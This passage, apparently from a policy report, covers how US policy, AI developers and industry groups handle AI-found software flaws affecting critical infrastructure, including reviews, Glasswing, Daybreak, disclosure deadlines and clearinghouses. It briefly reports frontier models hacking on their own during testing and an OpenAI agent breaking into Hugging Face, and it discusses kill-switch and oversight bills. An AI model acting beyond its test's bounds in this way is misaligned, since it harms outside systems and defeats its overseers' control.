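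The middle stage matters most for a water plant because the manufacturer of its controllers could then use the new model to search its own products for flaws. The order sets no minimum length for this stage, so a developer could give its partners three months or three days. The government's 30 days help the plant only if officials use that time to find and report flaws, or to persuade the developer to wait.

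The developer and the government are supposed to choose the partners together. Early access could be worth a lot to a bank or a security company, so the choice is a commercial favor as well as a security measure. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but deciding which firms see a powerful model first comes fairly close to doing that. If the aim is to protect infrastructure, the best partners are probably the companies whose software runs in thousands of plants and the maintainers of shared libraries, because one fix from any of them reaches more utilities than giving one utility early access would.

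Agencies had until 1 August to write the rules. In late July, it was still unsettled how reviews would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). In August, an official said the rules were final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But as of 10 September, the White House still had not released them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

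The agencies finished the work roughly on time, but in September a hospital group that wanted to become a trusted partner could not look up how to do so. The reasons for classifying the tests don't easily apply to the rules for choosing partners.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

Under a clause meant to reassure developers, nothing in the order's section on new models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only what officials can base on that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the order doesn't change the agencies' other legal powers.

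The administration also used other means to stop models. In the same period, it banned Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable models to foreign users, and Anthropic responded by freezing almost all access worldwide, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to comply with the order.

Hogue-Spears, a commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, argues that existing national-security laws offer "no obvious basis for compelled model submission". On that view, the scheme is voluntary because the government would need Congress to pass a law before it could force companies to hand over their models.

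The government may be unable to demand a model but still able to make business very difficult for a developer that doesn't offer one. A company that has just seen Anthropic lose most of its access to customers will probably offer its model voluntarily.

In July, the Congressional Research Service pointed to other weaknesses in the scheme. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could prove too narrow, or the review could be too short to find much. It also warned that a government that collects details of the most capable models becomes a target itself. In November, hackers breached the Treasury, one of the three agencies responsible for designing the scheme.

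A larger gap is that the scheme depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. When the FBI looked at the machines behind ARTEX attacks, it mostly found Chinese models, and DeepSeek has no obvious reason to send the NSA an early copy of its models. If the best models stay closed and American for a while, the order is still useful because it covers the most dangerous ones first. But AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind suggests that this period would last only months.

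### Advice from the allies

On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published a joint warning on *the AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

The agencies addressed executives and boards, not technicians, and asked them to do five things: limit outside connections and isolate systems that don't need to be exposed, install patches faster, deal with legacy systems that no longer get support, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse for a breach on the assumption that one will happen. The agencies also urged defenders to use AI themselves to find flaws earlier and notice odd behavior on their networks.

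The directors admitted that "these actions are not new". They gave no evidence for the timeline of months, although AISI's results from the spring lend it some support. Their message is useful mainly because it addresses board members, who can approve the money to replace an old controller. The plant's engineer has usually known for years that the controller is a problem.

The advice on patching is hard to follow. The agencies say delay adds the most risk in operational systems with long update cycles, but a utility can't shorten those cycles at will. It has to wait for the manufacturer to test the patch, and then for a day when the pumps can stop.

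Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose chief executive signed the statement, had warned operators some weeks earlier to expect a "vulnerability patch wave" as AI speeds up exploitation. The security company IOActive (2026) reports both the warning and a claim by the NCSC's chief executive that 75% of attacks on UK critical infrastructure over the past year had links to hostile states. If the figure is right, most of the attackers British operators face can afford good models and have time to use them, but it doesn't show how often those attackers used AI.

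Neither the joint statement nor the idea of a patch wave comes with funding or legally binds operators.

### AI in the control room

An order about hostile AI does little to protect a utility that has put a model in charge of its own equipment. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) address that problem in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, but that few safeguards have appeared to match.

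They think utilities are repeating a pattern from the 1990s with AI, and with more at stake. In that decade utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, a bit at a time, and they have struggled with the security consequences ever since. A model that fails at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but one that fails while controlling a utility might cut off the power or the water.

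The paper also points out that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A model that helps run a grid may need power from that grid. It predicts that AI will gradually replace human workers, leaving fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong. Ukrainian distributors restored power by hand in 2015, which a company that had let its crews go could not do.

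The paper is fairly convincing on timing. A utility can choose how to install a model now, but removing one after ten years of building around it would be expensive. It is less certain how much utilities already depend on AI, because the term covers everything from decades-old statistical forecasting to an agent that can open a valve, and only some of these systems could cause a blackout.

The government has tried to measure this risk before, with little success. Each sector's lead agency had to send the Department of Homeland Security a first assessment of its AI risks by January 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the department's instructions had not required agencies to fully measure how likely an attack was or how much harm it could do. Without both measurements, the government could not determine whether AI in hospitals deserved more attention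 than AI in dams.

In May 2026 the Five Eyes governments published guidance advising organizations to deploy AI agents in small steps and keep people overseeing them, ExecutiveGov reports. The advice is sound for agents that control the chlorine dose, but like the June statement, it is not binding.

### The Energy Department and the grid

The Department of Energy has a part in all three problems. Two of its programs predate frontier models but suit the present threat quite well. In CyTRICS, national laboratories take apart and test grid equipment from manufacturers that volunteer, and tell them about any flaws they find. The other program pays for better security at rural and town-owned electric utilities. In 2021, Congress provided $250 million for it over five years, which is a lot of money for a small utility, but the United States has thousands of utilities.

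The department's researchers reported in 2024 that the industry had long used machine learning to analyze data from sensors, meters and power plants, and that newer generative models could help plan and run the grid. They also warned that, without built-in safeguards, those models can give different answers to the same question. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) describes their findings. Varied answers may be acceptable when an engineer is drafting a permit application, but not when the model is switching a transformer.

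The newest task comes from NSPM-11, a separate memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June, which is mostly about using AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the Energy Secretary, along with defense and intelligence officials, to work with companies on protecting data centers and advanced AI technology. The help could include shared intelligence, joint tests and technical support.

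### Bills in Congress

Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security introduced four bills on 18 November. As described so far, none would impose duties on operators or pay for new controllers.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Morgan Luttrell of Texas, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to work out what caused major incidents and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and could not regulate anyone or assign legal blame, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. This may be the most useful of the four. CISA has given few details of the attacks it has handled involving ARTEX and similar tools, and a board that published its findings could show whether any of them came close to reaching physical equipment such as pumps. The limits on the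 board's power should also help, since companies talk more freely to investigators who can't fine them.

The AI INSIGHT Act, from Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, covers AI as a component only in civilian federal agencies. An agency would have to know which AI agents run on its network, limit each to the access its task requires, monitor what it does and be able to switch it off. A power company could already adopt the same four rules.

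The BRIDGE AI Act, from Vince Fong of California, would let CISA test a program for borrowing specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. The SECURE IT Act, from Andy Ogles of Tennessee, would write into law Homeland Security's existing role as lead agency for information technology.

All four bills will expire if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The investigations board bill has a Democratic co-sponsor, Ritchie Torres of New York, and could be reintroduced under the new majority. But that majority seems more interested in AI companies than in CISA's hiring. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that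 House Democrats plan to investigate those companies and push for new rules after frontier models carried out hacks on their own during testing, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, departs further from the June order on testing than any other bill. It would make the voluntary review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports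 Gottheimer's main argument, that private testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

He is probably right about the clearances. The deadline also answers part of the White House's complaint about burdensome regulation, because a slow agency couldn't delay a model indefinitely. But a legal requirement would still leave a gap for foreign open-weight models. A second bill from Gottheimer would ban Chinese ones from government devices, which may protect the government but wouldn't stop an attacker in another country from using them.

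The AI Kill Switch Act would let the federal government intervene after an AI system is released. Ted Lieu of California, the incoming chair of the House Democrats' caucus, introduced the bill in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers of the largest systems to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

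Ted Lieu introduced his AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. As written, it might well not have covered the breach that prompted it, which began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released.

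### Should the AI industry be a sector of its own?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, wants the President to go further and add AI to the 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors. Its August report defines the proposed sector broadly, including the companies that develop models, the data centers that run them, the designers and makers of the chips, and the services that deliver AI to customers.

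Designation would give the AI industry a lead agency, a place in the national risk management plan, intelligence estimates about threats to the industry, and a list of the companies whose failure would do the most harm. The report argues that designation would also make AI companies subject to the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. In return, they would get services, often free, such as help after a breach, security software and live threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

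The case for a lead agency is simplest for data centers. Iranian drones have already attacked some Amazon data centers. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the think tank American Security Project, says that without a designation, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centers or leading the response to an attack.

CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector. Its members must provide a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must not already manage the risk, and the sector must stand to gain from federal coordination. The report argues that AI passes all four. Its evidence on disruption is mostly about how many people use AI, such as a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional software developers used AI tools every day. But heavy use doesn't show that an outage would be debilitating. A programmer who loses an AI assistant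 for a day works more slowly, while a town that loses its water for a day has an emergency. AI would pass this test more easily if the Carnegie paper's warning about utilities came true.

The space and bioeconomy industries sought the same status, but the government left both out when it renewed its list of sectors in 2024. Officials said that space systems already ran through so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't unusual enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no regulator equipped to handle its risks, and that it faces threats other sectors don't, such as poisoned training data and stolen models.

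That deals with the bioeconomy fairly well but not with space. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop that CISA should lead because "AI will just be so prevalent across different infrastructure". Officials gave nearly the same reason for refusing to make space its own sector.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects a dispute over which agency would be in charge. He went through a similar one over space, and says every agency has to agree on a leader before the paperwork can proceed. CISA would have rivals for the role, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have both taken larger roles in AI policy under Trump. CISA also has about a third fewer staff than it used to, and would be taking on a large new industry.

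It may be quicker to add individual companies to existing sectors, which CISA's director can do under ANCHOR-CI, the framework that has let companies and agencies confer again since July. OpenAI and Anthropic could join the information technology sector, which Homeland Security already leads. They would not get an agency devoted to AI or standards written for it, but the change would not require agreement across the whole government.

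Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk center and is one of the Carnegie authors, thinks the big AI developers and data center operators will get critical-infrastructure status one way or another. He is less sure that being a sector means much. He told CyberScoop that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". The long closure of the food industry's center for sharing warnings supports his point.

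These measures would not patch a water plant's controller, but they could help protect the plant by making the best AI models harder to steal. Defenders have their few months' lead only because these models are kept on computers that their developers control. A spy who copied a model's parameters could run it without safeguards or monitoring, and defenders would lose their lead over that attacker the same day.

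## How AI developers and industry groups find and report flaws

Anthropic and OpenAI have used those months to try to find flaws in other people's software with their own models before attackers can. The searches find far more flaws than anyone can fix. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629.

### From code to report

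A search begins with a program's source code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's main search effort, describes tools that have the model map the code, choose the parts an attacker would most want to reach, and start more copies of itself to read those parts. The copies report possible flaws, which Anthropic calls candidates. In the example of the volunteer's library, a candidate might be that the code for unpacking messages never checks their length.

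The model can test that guess on an isolated machine by giving the library an overlong message and seeing whether it crashes. A crash shows the mistake is real, but outsiders may have no way to reach the faulty code. OpenAI's scanning product, Codex Security, therefore tries to work out whether anyone could reach the code, then drafts a patch and checks that it works.

The model also rates each flaw's severity, from low to critical, and it tends to rate too high. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers may have some reason to play down flaws in their own software, but they also know how people use it.

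Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce candidate flaws, rate them again and write up the real ones for the software's maintainers. It also sends maintainers many reports that the firms have not checked.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 by giving about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. The organizations were mostly technology and finance companies, plus the Pentagon, according to Tech Brew. The partners searched their own software for flaws, while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects.

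Press coverage, such as TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, often repeats that the project found 10,000 significant flaws in a month. The number comes from Anthropic, which reported on 22 May that after one month partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs of all kinds, 400 of which count toward that total. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

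The partners' total later grew to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check these figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the refusal to release details a big problem and thought there was "something fishy about the data". But some results are visible in finished products. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after testing it with Mythos Preview.

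Anthropic publishes much more about its own search for flaws in open-source software. The November figures below come from its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May totals for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), who copied them to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the other May figures come from Anthropic's progress report.

| Flaws of all severities in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
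|---|---|---|
| Candidates proposed by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, up from one in sixteen in May. The patched flaws made up about one in sixty of all the candidates, most of which nobody had yet looked at.

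By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and judged 6,009 of them real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports of flaws confirmed this way. Most of its reports, 3,225 in all, went directly to maintainers without the firms' confirmation, and Anthropic notes on its dashboard that these may contain false positives. Some of the confirmed flaws turned out to be duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report the rest faster.

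In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the maintainers' 90 days remained, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle reports already had too much to do. The first reason no longer explains why flaws reported in the spring lack known patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than half of those reports would still have no known patch, unless many were duplicates.

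VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and employs Garrity, found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the 217 as the whole project's result, which is too harsh because it leaves out everything the partners fixed in their own products. The ledger may also lag behind the dashboard, since it shows a finding's details only when its disclosure period ends. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping.

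VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, since the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly resolves this by explaining that the percentage counts any real bug, including one that was already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix. The percentage is a fair measure of whether the model reports bugs that don't exist, but it overstates how many reports are worth a maintainer's time. In November, Anthropic lowered its totals for reported flaws after finding that many were duplicates of one another.

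Patching goes much faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product built on Anthropic's publicly available models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says these patches came faster than open-source ones because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Mozilla's quick fixes fit that explanation.

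The open-source work could matter a good deal to the water utility. One published finding is a flaw in open62541, a library that industrial machines use to exchange data, and another is a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the library's maintainer ships a fix, and a controller that contains the library may still run the old version for years.

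### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's effort, Daybreak, leans more toward selling and sharing tools than toward a single large search. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, reports that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged that about 500,000 more were fixed.

These numbers measure something different from Glasswing's, though they look far better. OpenAI doesn't say how serious the findings were or how many there were in total, so readers can't calculate what share was fixed. When an automated check finds that a flaw is gone, a programmer may only have rewritten that part of the code for another reason. Software owners probably did much of this work on their own code, where Anthropic's products also got quick results. Patch Day Alert's *Daybreak shipped without a single number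 of its own* criticized the lack of results when Daybreak launched, and the June figures address only part of that criticism.

Patch the Planet, the open-source part of Daybreak, is a better comparison for Glasswing. OpenAI pays security engineers, mainly from the company Trail of Bits, to work with maintainers who have agreed to take part. The engineers ask maintainers what they want examined and how they prefer to receive reports, then check the model's findings, remove duplicates and test patches before passing anything on. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce the maintainers' burden.

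In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs, opened 51 issues and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Maintainers had already fixed 19 of the issues, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. By late October, Trail of Bits had counted 2,036 reports on 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision.

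About 23% of the flaws Patch the Planet reported had been fixed, roughly twice the rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. Supplying a checked patch with each report probably helps. But the maintainers had volunteered for Patch the Planet, while Anthropic wrote to 680 projects, some of which may have had nobody free to answer. Patch the Planet's approach also needs skilled engineers, and it had handled fewer than half as many reports.

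### The developers' own deadlines

For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it is not, instead of the current 90. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, which can be extended by another seven. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes the flaw when the deadline passes.

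Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch is available before publishing the full technical details. Project Zero stopped using the same 30-day wait in November.

The shorter deadline will be hard for some maintainers to meet. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a volunteer who receives three at once and fixes them one after another needs six weeks, which is longer than the 30-day deadline and about as long as the deadline plus its extension. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch, and it usually accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is. If it does both, the deadlines should be bearable.

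Anthropic's policy also says that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding before the company reports it, but its record on this promise is mixed. Nearly two-thirds of the reports counted in November had gone out without the outside check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but Anthropic doesn't say that every maintainer who received them had asked.

OpenAI's June announcement sets no deadline for disclosure. Researchers in Patch the Planet follow each project's existing disclosure process, which puts less pressure on maintainers but does not push slow projects to act faster.

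### The people who receive the reports

Most open-source projects have very few maintainers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down. In June, Techzine described maintainers as inundated with AI-generated fixes, most of them useless.

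The best record of how report quality changed comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into many devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, stopped paying rewards for flaw reports in January 2026. According to Patch Day Alert, curl had received seven AI-generated reports in one week, and none described a real vulnerability. Later, Mythos Preview produced five findings about curl. According to Garrity's summary of Stenberg's account, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. By November, curl had published verdicts on 34 reports from Anthropic's newer service, OSS Scanner, and had judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

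The share of reports that curl didn't reject rose from none to one in five and then to nearly half. The samples are tiny, and the tools behind the January reports are unknown. Still, the trend matches what experts told Cybersecurity Dive in August. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, said worry about validation was "probably a bit outdated" because organizations had learned to separate real flaws from invented ones. He has an interest in making this claim because he sells a service that does this sorting.

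Better reports don't necessarily mean less work for maintainers, who can dismiss an obviously silly report in a minute but may spend an afternoon on a plausible one that turns out to be wrong. OSS Scanner is free and sends results only to projects that sign up, but it leaves much of the checking to them. Anthropic itself checked a sample of 97 serious findings from 48 projects and judged 85 fit for coordinated disclosure and only one a false positive, according to The Geek's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*. That result is hard to reconcile with curl's verdicts. The difference is probably partly because curl is unusually well examined and partly because Anthropic is a more generous judge.

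Duplicate reports also waste time. If several companies scan the same popular library with similar models, its maintainer may get several reports of one flaw in the same week. Projects also sometimes patch a flaw before the finder reports it. Garrity found 18 such cases among the flaws Anthropic reported.

Some developers resent being blamed for the backlog. In an argument over GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, one participant on a security mailing list wrote that projects that reject truthful reports put their users at risk. Eli Schwartz, whom Perez (2026) quotes in a reply, answered that OpenAI, Anthropic and the other big companies behind the Linux Foundation were the ones putting users at risk. He has a point about the workload, because the companies choose how many reports to produce and volunteers do most of the work that follows. But the flaws were already in the software, and attackers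 who found them with a similar model wouldn't tell the maintainer.

Anthropic has begun to look for alternatives to reporting flaws one at a time. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an October project in which Claude examined 25 programs for code that they unnecessarily expose to strangers. Blocking that access protects against every undiscovered flaw in the code at once. The maintainers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant machines, released a version in which people who haven't logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code. One such change could spare a maintainer dozens of separate reports.

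### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

Three industry schemes appeared in mid-2026 to stand between the finders and the maintainers. They differ mostly in who gets the fix first.

Akrites is the closest to a public service. The Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation launched it at the end of June with more than 20 founding members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026). The founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and banks such as Citi. Members contribute engineers, expertise and money. A shared response team removes duplicate reports, confirms the flaws and works with maintainers on fixes. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites plans to maintain it. All parties then publish at the same time, under what the Linux Foundation calls a single disclosure process.

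The Open Source Security Foundation already wrote standards and built tools for maintainers. Akrites adds a team that handles particular flaws before they become public, as InfoQ (2026) explains. The response team and the maintainers learn of a flaw first, and everyone else is then supposed to get the fix at the same time. According to SecurityWeek, Akrites also plans to help critical infrastructure install fixes. Neither of the other schemes makes this a main purpose. Infosecurity Magazine expected Akrites's platform to start work in September.

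Corbet, a longtime Linux kernel developer, doubts that this secrecy will help, because if one company's model can find a flaw, another's can too, and an embargo may only delay the fix. Someone replied that this holds mainly for the easy flaws. Who is right depends on how often attackers' models find the same flaws as defenders' models, and nobody has published good figures on that. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger don't measure this overlap, because they came from one company running its own models repeatedly.

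Early knowledge of flaws is a benefit of membership in Athena, which Chainguard launched in June. Its founding members include JPMorganChase, BNY, Cisco, Cloudflare and Docker. They pool the flaws they have found in open-source software, including some found with models they can use through Glasswing and Daybreak. Chainguard patches the flaws in private and rebuilds the software as hardened versions, which members can install before the flaws become public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*.

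Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* reports that Athena had processed 20,000 findings and produced patches for 500 projects by launch. Three weeks later, Chainguard (2026) counted more than 40,000 findings, 42% of them high or critical in severity. The company didn't say how many findings were duplicates or how many patches had reached the public versions of the software, which a controller manufacturer outside the group would use.

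Some outsiders do benefit. CX Today's *Athena Coalition Aims to Keep AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Out of Customer-Facing Systems* describes how members such as Cloudflare can block attempts to exploit a flaw as traffic passes through their networks, which protects customers who don't know the flaw exists. This could protect a hospital's website, but it wouldn't do much for a pump controller on a private network.

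IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell subscriptions to Lightwell and say they are committing $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to it, according to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat believe they have the answer*. The engineers come from the companies' existing staff, so it is unclear how many will be doing new work. Subscribers can report flaws and receive patches that the companies have tested, including patches for libraries that Red Hat doesn't bundle with its own products, according to ChannelE2E's *IBM, Red Hat launch open source security project for AI Era* and NAND Research.

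A basic service, Lightwell Network, opened to customers in July. The fuller service, Clearinghouse Premier, was initially open only to financial firms (Bushell-Embling, 2026, *Red Hat, IBM launch open source threat remediation tool*). Badani, a Red Hat executive quoted by longform.social, said the companies want every fix they give customers to reach the developers of the original code. If this happens quickly, customers are mainly paying for testing and support, but if it happens slowly, they are also paying to be protected sooner than other users of the same library.

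The memberships overlap a good deal. Chainguard, which runs Athena, belongs to Akrites, as do IBM and Red Hat, which run Lightwell. A company that finds a new flaw may therefore be able to report it to any of three private schemes, as well as to the maintainer, CERT/CC and the government's Gold Eagle. Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that for each flaw "there's going to be some flowchart about who you tell in what order". No such flowchart exists yet, but he hopes the schemes will cooperate.

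### Who gets to look first

There are good reasons to give a few large organizations early access. One fix from a controller manufacturer can reach every plant that buys from it, and releasing the model to everyone would have given attackers the same tool on the same day. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

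The argument is weaker for partners that mainly protect themselves, since a bank that fixes its own systems does not protect a hospital. It is weaker still when partners keep what they learn to themselves. Anthropic at first required Glasswing participants to keep their discoveries confidential, which Tech Brew reports the partners had requested. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes criticism that the rule risked leaving smaller organizations exposed. Financial regulators had also privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

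In May, Anthropic relented and allowed its partners to share their findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they follow the usual disclosure practices, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). Sharing is optional, so a small utility still depends on a larger company deciding to tell it what it has found.

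The developers' main response has been to give more organizations access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. Many were vendors whose code others rely on, and Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people with the fewest partners, but it means that a town's water plant won't qualify on its own. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access eventually.

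In October, according to CNA, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its existing Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams access to Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. Infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers can apply to the lowest tier, Defense, which covers work such as responding to incidents. A tier for authorized break-in tests is open only to organizations. The least restricted tier is for a small group that may test safety-critical systems such as power grids. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier automatically, so they keep their advantage, though others can now get much closer to their level of access.

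OpenAI has argued more openly against concentrating these tools in a few hands, but it limits its most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders it has verified. It plans for most organizations to benefit through security companies that use its models in their own products. This is probably more useful for a utility with no security staff, which can buy a finished service, but it means another firm also decides what the utility is told and when.

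Foreign operators face an extra obstacle because Anthropic vets members of its least restricted tier together with the US government. The US government therefore has a say in whether a European grid company can test its own equipment with the best tools. Such access can also disappear at short notice, as it did when the administration banned offering Mythos to foreign users. OpenAI has signed access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with EU institutions including the bloc's cybersecurity agency. These agreements give some countries a second source, but OpenAI is also an American company.

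## How the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to work

The US government wants a say in who may use these models and in what happens to the flaws they find. Gold Eagle is its attempt to influence how those flaws are handled. Officials have explained little about how it works. Most of the detail they have given comes from one paragraph of the June order, a July press briefing and an August fact sheet, which don't fully agree.

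### A broad order and a narrower tool

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary until 2 July 2026 to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". He had to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join if they wished.

The Federal Register text covers almost every stage of handling a flaw. The clearinghouse "coordinates and deconflicts" scanning, so that several parties don't unknowingly search the same software. It also finds flaws and checks that they are real, then coordinates and prioritizes fixes and patch distribution. For the volunteer's message-unpacking library from the earlier example, this would mean picking the library for a scan, finding the missing length check, helping the volunteer write a patch, and getting the patch to the company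 that makes the water plant's controllers.

The White House (2026) announced the launch on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, and claimed that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws. On a press call that day, a senior official said "a team of industry and government engineers" would rank the flaws and fix them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official added that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would help search for flaws.

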